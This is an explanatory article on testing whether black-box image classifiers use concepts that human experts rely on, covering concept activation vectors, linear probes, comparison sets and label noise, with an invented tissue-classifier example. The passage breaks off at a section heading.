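# Checking a black-box model against human knowledge with concepts

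## What it means to check a model against human knowledge

Checking a machine-learning model against human knowledge means finding out whether it relies on the factors an expert in the subject would rely on and ignores those the expert would ignore. This is part of interpretability, the research field that tries to explain in human terms how models arrive at their outputs. For example, a hospital may have software that sorts tissue images into cancerous and healthy and does well on old cases, though no one there can follow how it classifies them. The staff can test whether the software uses concepts they already have words for, without reconstructing the whole calculation.

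In a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, divided interpretability into two branches. Researchers in the science branch run experiments on a model to learn its details. Kim had done most of her own work in the other branch, interpretability for responsible AI, which requires only that people understand a model well enough to use it safely. She compared this to using a chainsaw. She does not fully understand how one works, but she can learn from the manual what to be careful of, so she would rather use it than spend five hours with a handsaw, which is easier to understand.

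Kim proposed to get that kind of understanding of a model by "confirming that useful human knowledge is reflected in the tool". Her example was a doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer from images of cell specimens. Without the model, the doctor might look for fused glands (glands that have grown into one another) and consider the patient's age and any past chemotherapy. If she learns that the model also depends on such factors, she has some reason to think that it has not picked up a chance correlation in the data.

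The chainsaw analogy is imperfect because the engineers who wrote the manual understood the chainsaw and had a record of accidents to draw on. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, or a comparable record of its failures, so whoever checks one has to work out what to check for as well as do the checking.

Kim's two branches have also moved closer together since 2019. The science branch now includes mechanistic interpretability, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as an attempt to specify a network's computations comprehensively. As the title suggests, safe use is a large part of the motive. Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved close to Kim's "just enough". Nanda reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work it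 can test on current models against concrete safety goals.

Kim told Quanta that interpretability should help people recognize when a system is unsafe. She said her work was not really about creating trust, because people are gullible and easy to fool into trusting something. The doctor should therefore test for irrelevant concepts as well as relevant ones. If she finds that the cancer model depends on a bluish colour artefact in the images, that fault alone can be enough to reject it. Finding that the model depends on a relevant concept, such as fused glands, doesn't rule out such a fault, because the model can depend on both at once.

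### Pixels, activations and concepts

A neural network is a long calculation done in steps called layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, typically three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products in many different combinations and applies a simple function to each sum, which gives a new list of numbers. Each later layer does the same to the list from the layer before it, and the last layer yields a score for each possible answer. During training, a program adjusts the weights little by little until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. The numbers that a layer computes for an input are its activations. A layer with m activations turns each image into a vector, which is a point in a space of m dimensions.

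Anyone who has the model's files can look up every value in it. Kim recalled that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks who directed AI research at Facebook at the time, considered them already "superinterpretable" for this reason. She answered that people do not think in such values. A person describing a dog would mention its puffy hair rather than the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to interpret. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* that AlexNet, an early image classifier that is small by present standards, has 62 million adjustable numbers. Yet they count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though a developer may find it overwhelming. They require an explanation's terms to come from domain knowledge, meaning what people in the field already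 know about the task.

A concept here is a property that people have a word or a rule for, like "striped" or "fused glands", and that they define for the check by examples or by a formula. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described the gap between the machine's vocabulary and the human one with two vector spaces. Pixel values and activations span the machine's space, E_m, and human concepts span the other, E_h. An interpretation is a function from E_m to E_h. Kim and colleagues accepted that this function may fail to explain some of what happens in E_m and will never cover every concept a person might have.

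Before concepts, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output. Each map covers one image, so a user who wants to know about cancer slides in general has to draw conclusions from many maps. A map also shows where the sensitive pixels are but not what the network computes from them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Kim gave another example in *Been Kim*, an essay that looked ahead to 2023. When a map traces the outline of an elephant, the highlighted pixels may matter because of the texture of the skin, though a viewer will naturally conclude that the network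 recognised the shape. A team at the University of Tübingen had found that such networks respond to texture more than to shape.

Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that their owners keep secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret but apparently not complicated. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Here, "black box" means a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, whether or not they can inspect the numbers inside it. Most methods for checking concepts need those numbers because they read or alter activations. An outsider who can only submit inputs and see outputs can still remove the blue tint from an image and see whether the score changes, but has no direct way to find out what the layers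 in between represent.

People can also ask a language model to explain itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, favour such conversations as a way for people to learn from a cooperative model. They think methods that examine the model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes uses, where a model might mislead its questioner.

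### Four claims that a check might support

Kim's account of the doctor contains several claims run together. The doctor wants to know that the model depends on fused glands, that it does what she would have done, and that no accidental correlation is at work. These can come apart, and there is a weaker claim beneath them, that the model registers fused glands at all. A check might therefore aim to show any of the following:

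- The model represents the concept: one can read the concept from its activations.
- The model uses the concept: changing the concept, and nothing else, changes the output.
- The model combines its concepts as people do, for instance by giving one sign weight only when another accompanies it.
- Little besides the chosen concepts drives the output.

Splitting the network in two at one layer shows why the first does not imply the others. The front part, f, turns an image x into activations f(x), and the back part, h, turns those activations into a score for cancer, h(f(x)). Only f determines whether that layer represents fused glands. The model may still not use that information, because the output of h may not depend on most of what the activations represent.

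Take an invented tissue-image classifier, simplified until the chosen layer has only three activations. G is 1 when the image shows fused glands and 0 otherwise; S does the same for a second sign of disease, and T for a blue tint. Suppose the pathologist's rule, also invented, is to call cancer only when both signs are present, which one can write as G × S. Here are four possible back parts for the network:

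| Score for cancer | Represents fused glands | Uses them | Combines the two signs as the pathologist does | Little else drives the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | yes | no | no | no |
| G + S | yes | yes | no | yes |
| G × S + 3T | yes | yes | yes | no |
| G × S | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations) would detect fused glands without error because the activations contain G, but the score does not depend on G.

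The model's accuracy would not reveal this either. Suppose that the pathologist's rule is always right in the hospital's archive, and that one laboratory stained all the cancer slides and left them bluish. The tint is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but that no expert would count as a reason for it. T and G × S always agree on the archive, so the first network and the last make identical predictions. The first network even gives slides with fused glands higher scores on average, because more of them are cancerous and therefore blue. The two networks differ only on slides from a laboratory that leaves no tint, where the first network gives every patient a score of zero.

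Real networks have learned shortcuts of this kind. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, whose network for reading chest X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient's lungs.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) uses Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together ("What if I see?") and finding out what a change would cause ("What if I do?"). A successful probe is evidence of the first kind. The claim that a model uses a concept needs the second kind, which comes from an intervention, where someone deliberately changes the input or the activations and checks whether the score changes. In the first network, switching G from 0 to 1 does not change the score. To learn how a model combines concepts, one has to vary them together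 and compare the results with the expert's rule. The last claim needs an estimate of how much of the model's performance the chosen concepts alone can account for.

Published work has often stopped at the first sort. Holmberg and his co-authors reviewed nine papers that tied a network's internal representations to human concepts. Three were medical, and the central evidence in all three was that what the network had learned agreed with how people see the problem. The reviewers classed this evidence as association because it gave readers no alternative decision to compare and served mainly to raise trust, which Kim had called the wrong goal.

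Researchers can be too quick to accept even the claim that a model represents a concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and are biased judges of whether a match is good. They expect careful inspection to show differences even where a machine's concept and a person's seem to match. In the invented example, G is "fused glands" by definition, but in a real network it would be some pattern that agrees with the pathologist's label on the images someone happened to try.

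All four claims are about the model, not the disease. If the pathologist's rule is wrong, the network in the last row reproduces the mistake.

### Explaining the model or replacing it

Rudin argues that where the stakes are high, people should build models they can understand from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation, as she uses the word, is usually a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original. Because the imitation is imperfect, it is wrong in some cases, and a user who knows that it is wrong in a tenth of cases cannot tell whether to trust it in a particular one.

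Rudin's more serious complaint is that an explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computes. Most models that predict re-arrest depend explicitly on age and criminal history and not on race, but in her datasets both factors correlate with race. An imitation of such a model could therefore match its predictions closely by using race, which would give the false explanation that the original model predicts a man's arrest because he is black. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this error when they accused COMPAS of depending on race.

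The argument from imperfect copies mostly doesn't apply to concept checks that read or alter the model's own activations, because they don't build an imitation of the model or claim to explain everything it does. The example of race does apply. A concept that is only correlated with something the model uses can look as if the model used it, as fused glands did in the first network above. Kim later wrote that many explanation tools had behaved in ways their makers did not expect. Some gave explanations of an untrained model that nobody could distinguish from those of a trained one. She concluded that the field needed more of the science branch, alongside the building of tools.

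Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model using little more than age and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. She argues that a finite dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. The evidence is strongest for tables whose columns are already meaningful. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with a typical head. These networks were approximately as accurate as the ones they were derived from. (Networks that pass every decision through a set of named concepts are also designed to be readable.) She admits that readable models take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations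 have no analysts able to build them. She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

Quanta's interviewer asked Kim the same question: why not make systems interpretable from the beginning? She replied that opaque models were already everywhere, doing important work, many of them at Google. She said "good luck with that" to anyone who proposed to build replacements. She was concerned about people who are given a model they cannot change and still have to use it safely. Kim and colleagues had already argued in the 2017 paper that starting again is expensive for users who have a model that performs well.

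Even if this reply is right, a readable model might be as good. The reply concerns models already in service and has little force when a hospital is choosing a new one, which is where Rudin's rule would apply. If a hospital's classifier is already running, her argument is a reason to replace it but does not help the staff decide whether to rely on it in the meantime. On that narrower question, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin writes that even an "explainable" model, the kind she argues against, would have revealed the problem with the X-ray network.

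## Choosing the concepts and the examples that define them

To test whether a classifier depends on fused glands, people must first list fused glands as a concept and decide which images count as showing them. They usually make these decisions before they look inside the model, and a poor choice can spoil every later test.

### From expert knowledge to predictions

The list of concepts starts with what experts already look for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives examples that pathologists recognise, including dead tissue, dividing cells and the border of a tumour. The expert also has to say which way each factor moves her judgement, and under what conditions, because a model can depend on the right factor in the wrong way. Sometimes a written standard supplies this information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept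 Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, took their concepts from the Nottingham system for grading breast cancer, under which pathologists give higher grades to larger cell nuclei. So a model that followed the system should score tissue as more suspicious when its nuclei are larger.

The list also needs factors that should make no difference. Experts may forget to mention these because they have learned to ignore them, so it helps to also ask the people who prepare the images. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues used 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts for a classifier of melanoma, a skin cancer, and labelled three possible distractions by hand: a ruler in the photograph, dark corners and dark borders. For tissue slides, the stain is an obvious factor to include, since each laboratory has its own staining procedure. *Current Pathology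 Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large pathology models and found that, in most of them, the activations grouped images more clearly by medical centre than by biological class.

The expert should write down the expected results before anyone runs a test, because it is easy to find a reason for a result afterwards. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's warning that researchers are biased judges of a match applies here. Graziani and her co-authors found that contrast, a measure of texture inside the nuclei, raised their network's tumour score, and that correlation, another texture measure, lowered it. They said that both findings agreed with the Nottingham system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. They may be right, but a reader cannot tell whether they would have said the same if the two effects had been reversed.

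Take the invented tissue classifier again, now with a fuller rule from the pathologist, also invented. She names three concepts and writes down a prediction for each:

- Fused glands should raise the malignancy score.
- Visible change from earlier treatment should make fused glands count for less, because treatment can deform glands that are not cancerous.
- A bluish stain should not matter.

The prediction about treatment concerns treatment change combined with fused glands. She also notes that she makes no prediction about how treatment change should affect the score when the glands are not fused, so that nobody later counts a result there as a success or a failure.

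### Four ways to define a concept

The simplest way to define a concept is to have an expert pick examples by hand. This works for anything she can recognise, including concepts that no dataset covers. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 images per concept, based on tests of how well a simple classifier could tell concept images from random ones. Subtle concepts may need more. The risk is that the expert will choose clear textbook cases, or whatever her archive contains.

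A labelled dataset saves the work of collecting examples for each concept. Broden, a common choice for photographs, combines four image collections and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. But few such datasets exist, and *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers have chosen datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels.

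A formula gives a number instead of a yes or no. Graziani and her co-authors used 300 image patches of breast tissue on which people had already outlined the nuclei, and computed the nuclei's average area, elongation and texture. Anyone can repeat such a measurement exactly, which makes formulas attractive in fields like chess, where a program can calculate a concept from the board position. But a formula may still miss what experts mean by a concept. The relevant Nottingham criterion, pleomorphism, includes variation in the size of the nuclei, which average area does not measure.

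Finally, another model can do the labelling. In *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a large language model reads pathology reports and rates five concepts on ordered scales, such as cell division from "absent" to "high". If a report does not mention a concept, training skips that label, because the sign may still have been present. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) uses CONCH, a model trained on tissue images paired with text, to score how well each image patch matches a phrase. CONCH gave patches of fat cells high scores for "fibrous tissue", so the researchers added a step to filter out concepts that it misidentified.

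### The comparison set

Most methods learn a concept by comparing the model's activations for examples of the concept with its activations for a set of comparison images. A program looks for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV). The calculation doesn't use the concept's name, such as "fused glands", so the vector represents whatever distinguishes the two groups of images.

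Suppose the pathologist takes her examples from the hospital's archive, where most slides with fused glands are blue, and draws the comparison images at random from the rest of the archive. The tint separates the two groups almost as well as the glands do, so a probe can learn the tint, the glands, or a mixture of both. A shared background causes the same problem in photographs. If every example of "striped" is a zebra on grass, the grass becomes part of the concept. The remedy is to choose comparison images that match the examples in everything except the concept.

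The vector also depends on the comparison set. If the comparison slides contain no glands, the vector may represent glands in general rather than fused glands. The pathologist needs comparison slides with separate glands to isolate the fusing.

Nicolson and colleagues faced this choice with their melanoma classifier, for which they used 70 images per concept. Their vectors for clinical concepts separated the concept images from random skin images with only 50 to 65% accuracy, which is little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they instead used comparison images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. This was still well below the 80 to 90% for rulers and dark edges, which are much easier to see. The second comparison also changed what the vectors meant. The experts had labelled several features as regular, irregular or absent, and a vector that separates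 irregular streaks from no streaks may represent streaks in general rather than irregular ones.

*Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of comparison data "rather arbitrary" and notes that the scores computed from a vector may depend strongly on that choice. One precaution is to draw several comparison sets and see whether the result holds. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) repeated each test 20 times with new concept and comparison sets. For some tests, its concept images came only from benign lesions, so melanoma could not be what the examples had in common.

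Better examples cannot separate two concepts that the model has merged. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely in the training images, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When red and triangles appeared only together, the two vectors became almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

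For the tissue classifier, the pathologist can set up the examples as follows:

| Concept | Examples | Comparison images | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused glands | Slides with fused glands, from several laboratories | Slides with separate glands, with the same mix of stains and treatment | Raises the malignancy score |
| Change from earlier treatment | Slides on which she can see the change | Slides without it, with the same share of fused glands and of cancers | Makes fused glands raise the score by less |
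| Bluish stain | Slides whose average colour passes a fixed threshold of blue | The same slides, recoloured to remove the tint | Leaves the score unchanged |

The stain is the easiest concept to isolate because software can change the colour of a slide without changing the tissue. For treatment change, she has to find real patients who match in other respects, and there may not be many.

### Examples from a different dataset

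Ramaswamy and his colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset can change an explanation. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and applied the same three explanation methods to it twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

The first method was a regression that predicted the network's answer from the objects people had labelled in each image. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. The second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets, including one that was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. (The count is 69 in an appendix to the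 preprint, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022).) The third method computed CAVs for 32 concepts. Both datasets produced vectors that detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. The fitting could also cause part of the difference, since many directions can separate the same two groups. Comparing vectors from two halves of one dataset would help tell these causes apart. The researchers advise choosing concept images that resemble the model's training data.

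Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to measure the resemblance. They studied systems that keep an existing network fixed, compute concept scores from its activations and pass only those scores to a final classifier. For such a system, they adapt a bound from learning theory:

error on the task's images ≤ error on the concept images + d/2 + two smaller terms

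Here d measures how different the two sets of images are. One of the smaller terms depends on the sample size, and the other is negligible if the concept means the same thing in both sets. To estimate d, one trains a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is e, d is about 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. The correlation between this estimate and the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 on bird photographs. The estimate doesn't require concept labels for the task's images, so a hospital could compare a textbook's pictures of fused glands with its own slides before using the pictures.

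### Systematic errors in machine-made labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues knew the true concepts in the artificial images, so they could also see how bad concept data affects a system. The task was to name single objects by shape, colour and texture, with 36 possible answers. The last two columns below compare a final classifier trained on the concept scores with one that applies the correct rule to those scores.

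| Source of the concept data | Concepts correct on the task's images | Answers correct, trained classifier | Answers correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
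| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier did well in every row, even where the concept scores were badly wrong, because it could use whatever information the scores contained. Good accuracy on the task is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Replacing the concepts with enough random directions also gave competitive accuracy.

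Random mistakes did little harm, but the mistakes of the three labelling models did a lot because of where they fell. Let δ(x) be the machine's label for image x minus the true label, and let a(x) be one of the network's activations. For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on the flawed labels is as good as training on the true ones if, for every activation, δ(x) × a(x) averages to zero over the images. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors occur where the activations for water are high, so the average is not zero and the layer learns that water is part of "boat".

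Grounding DINO's row also shows why a count of correct labels can mislead. It often failed to detect concepts that were present, but even a labeller that always misses a concept is right about every image without it. The test images were plain shapes on a white background, unlike the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on, so its failure rate may be different on real images. On bird photographs, however, the errors of all three labelling models still correlated with the network's activations.

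Random errors can also do harm. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) found that even moderate label noise hurt both the accuracy and the interpretability of networks that predict through named concepts. A pathologist who checks a sample of machine-made labels should record both how many are wrong and what the wrong ones have in common. If most of them are on blue slides, the concept is again mixed up with the stain.

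### Hard concepts and long lists

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs assumes that the network can recognise those objects more easily than it recognises bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training simple linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common ones were comparable. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts such as the colour of a body part and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five most important concepts in its explanation, which ranged from toilet (39.9%) down to screen door (9.6%).

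The comparison is somewhat uneven because the class scores came from networks trained for those classes, while a concept could be included with as few as 11 positive examples. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the network finds bathrooms by first finding screen doors. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. That is sensible advice for explaining a model, but not for checking it against human knowledge. If pathologists rely on fused glands and the classifier cannot detect them, the hospital needs to know, and dropping the concept would hide the failure. A hard concept should stay on the list, with enough good examples to rule out poor data as the cause of any failure to detect it.

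The number of concepts also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, they marked which concepts were present and guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. The fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

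With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 16 they recognised 61.0%, and with 32 they recognised 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Their guesses about the model were right about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, barely more than the 60% for people who saw only examples. When participants could choose between more accurate and simpler explanations, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

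The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, though recognition had already fallen as the number rose from 8 to 16. The participants were laypeople looking at everyday scenes, and a pathologist may cope better with concepts from her own field. Software can test hundreds of concepts, but an expert has to make a prediction, approve the examples and judge the result for each one. It makes sense to start with the factors that would change her diagnosis and the artefacts most likely to mislead the model.

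## Testing whether the model represents a concept

Once the pathologist has her examples, she can test the weakest of the four claims about her classifier, that it represents fused glands at all. The usual method is to train a probe on the model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to track how a network separates its output classes from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues later trained such probes on concepts instead of classes.

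### Training a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the example and comparison images through the model and record the activations of one layer, which gives a vector z for each image.
2. Set some of the images aside for testing.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the vectors of the remaining images.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right on the test images.
5. Repeat for other layers.

For a layer with m activations, the linear classifier computes

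s(z) = v · z + b = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₘzₘ + b

and answers "fused" when s(z) is above zero. Fitting means finding weights v and a constant b that make s positive for the examples and negative for the comparison images. Logistic regression, a common choice, converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the weights to make the correct answers as probable as possible. If the concept is a number, like the average area of the nuclei in Graziani's study, a regression that predicts the number takes the place of the classifier.

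The points where s(z) = 0 form a flat boundary through activation space, and v is perpendicular to it. Moving along v therefore raises the probe's score fastest, so v, scaled to length 1, serves as the concept activation vector.

The weight v₁ is the amount the score rises when the first activation increases by one and the others stay fixed, which is different from how strongly that activation responds to the concept. Suppose the first activation is G + T, where G stands for fused glands and T for blue tint (each 0 or 1), and the second is T alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives G, so a perfect probe for fused glands gives the second activation a weight of −1, even though that activation has nothing to do with glands.

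Researchers need to test a probe on new images because it can fit its training images too easily. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, each on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. This was almost inevitable, because when a layer has at least as many activations as there are training images, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups of those images, even groups chosen at random. Many boundaries separate the groups equally well, so the direction of v also depends on the fitting algorithm.

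For the tissue classifier, the test slides should come from different patients than the training slides, and preferably from different laboratories, because patches of the same slide are alike in many ways unrelated to glands.

In Alain and Bengio's experiments, linear probes separated the output classes more accurately in deeper layers. They explain that the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange the classes in a way that suits it. Probe accuracy for concepts changes less regularly with depth. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, probed a six-layer network trained on coloured shapes. Colours were easy to detect in every layer, while shapes and textures were harder to detect in an early layer than in later ones. Each layer computes its activations only from the layer before it, so it cannot add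 information about the image. If accuracy rises with depth, the network has therefore made the concept easier for a linear classifier to detect.

### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

A linear probe can only find a concept that the network has arranged along a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object in *Concept Activation Regions* that nothing in ordinary training makes a network do this, because training doesn't use the concept labels. In their example, a network sorts photographs into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If its last hidden layer places the animals at the four corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any one animal from the others, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A linear probe for "striped" would do badly, even though the layer keeps striped and plain animals in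 separate clusters.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore look for a region of activation space instead of a direction. They measure how close two activation vectors h₁ and h₂ are with a function such as

κ(h₁, h₂) = exp(−γ²‖h₁ − h₂‖²)

which is 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls. The concept's density at a point is the average closeness to the concept examples minus the average closeness to the comparison examples. A support vector classifier, which uses the same measure of closeness, then draws a curved boundary around the places where concept examples predominate. This is the concept activation region, and it can consist of several separate pieces.

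Curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than flat ones on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, especially in the deeper layers. Each concept had 200 examples and 200 comparison examples. But the advantage depends on the network. For a ResNet-50, another bird classifier, curved boundaries were 89% accurate and flat ones 87%.

They also measured the share of each class that fell inside a concept's region. This share correlated closely with the share of the class that people had labelled as showing the concept (1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds). This is good evidence that the regions match the labels, but it does not show that the network uses the concept to recognise the class.

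One drawback of this method is that a region has no single vector to step along, although one can compute a local direction at each point from how the density changes. A more flexible probe can also learn more of the concept on its own, which makes its success harder to attribute to the network.

In a medical example, Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether a network had rediscovered something doctors already knew. They trained a small network to predict death from prostate cancer, using the records of 171,942 American men whose cancer had not spread to other organs. The inputs were age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. Doctors combine the two scores into a grade from 1 to 5 that indicates how likely the cancer is to spread. The network never received the grade, but probes on its last hidden layer detected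 each grade in new patients with between 90% and 100% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the network had identified the grades implicitly.

These probes used flat boundaries, so the result is not evidence for curved regions. It is also weaker than it looks because the grade is a simple function of two inputs. Grade 1 means that the scores add up to 6 or less, and grade 5 that they add up to 9 or more. If the scores are entered as plain numbers, a linear probe could detect both grades from the inputs alone. Grade 4 means a total of 8, and no flat boundary can separate it from both grade 1 and grade 5, because the scores 4 and 4 lie exactly halfway between 3 and 3 (grade 1) and 5 and 5 (grade 5). The best evidence that the network computes the grades would be clearly higher probe accuracy on its activations than on its inputs, especially for grade 4.

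### What high accuracy can hide

If a layer does not contain a concept in linear form, the probe's accuracy will usually be low and the researcher will notice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined a less obvious failure, in which the probe scores well by detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. They took activations from a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their 148 concepts were objects from the Broden collection, such as buildings, dogs and cars. They tested each probe on 100 images with the object and 100 without, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

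To find out how well a probe could do without examples of the concept, they trained a second probe for each concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on images with and without horses. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horse images. They then trained a new probe to separate these look-alikes from ordinary images without horses. The new probe's training data contained no horses, but they tested it on the same task as the ordinary probe, telling images with horses from images without.

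The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the look-alike probes 74%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the look-alike probes' improvement over guessing was more than three-quarters as large as the ordinary probes'. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects that often appear together.

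Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely correlate with the concept, but their comparison does not show exactly how much. They used the ordinary probe to select images for the look-alike probe, so the procedure itself makes the two vectors somewhat similar. A horse probe might also mistake a cow for a horse because of its legs, which horses have too, rather than because of the grass.

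Other evidence does suggest that the probes rely on the background. The researchers generated artificial images that matched the vector for "car" as closely as possible, and these appeared to contain vegetation and pieces of road. Both became much fainter after the researchers subtracted the part of the "car" vector shared with the look-alike vector. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there shows that a picture was taken outdoors.

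They propose three kinds of measurement to use alongside accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is the probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that do not contain the concept. A linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the image, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline. The table gives averages over five runs for ordinary probes and for probes trained to match the object's outline. "Pooled" probes add up each feature over the whole image first, so they cannot learn that a feature matters only in one corner.

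| Type of probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probes were only slightly better than guessing. The probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy, although their accuracy was lower to begin with. Some of the drop may come from the network and not the probe, because a cut-out horse on a random background is an odd image for any classifier. One could check this by testing whether the network still recognises the horse.

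The third measurement, augmentation robustness, shows how far a probe's score changes when someone alters the image in a way that should not matter to the concept, for instance by mirroring it or removing its colour. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, the measure is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The value is 1 if the change never moves the activations along v. Ordinary probes scored 0.99 for mirroring and 0.94 for a new background, but almost any random direction would score close to 1 in a space with so many dimensions. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for deciding whether a single probe is good enough.

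The pathologist can adapt hard accuracy to her tissue slides, which have no background to replace. She can recolour the test slides, or collect slides on which fused glands appear without the features that usually accompany them, and then check whether the probe still works.

### How little it takes to encode a concept

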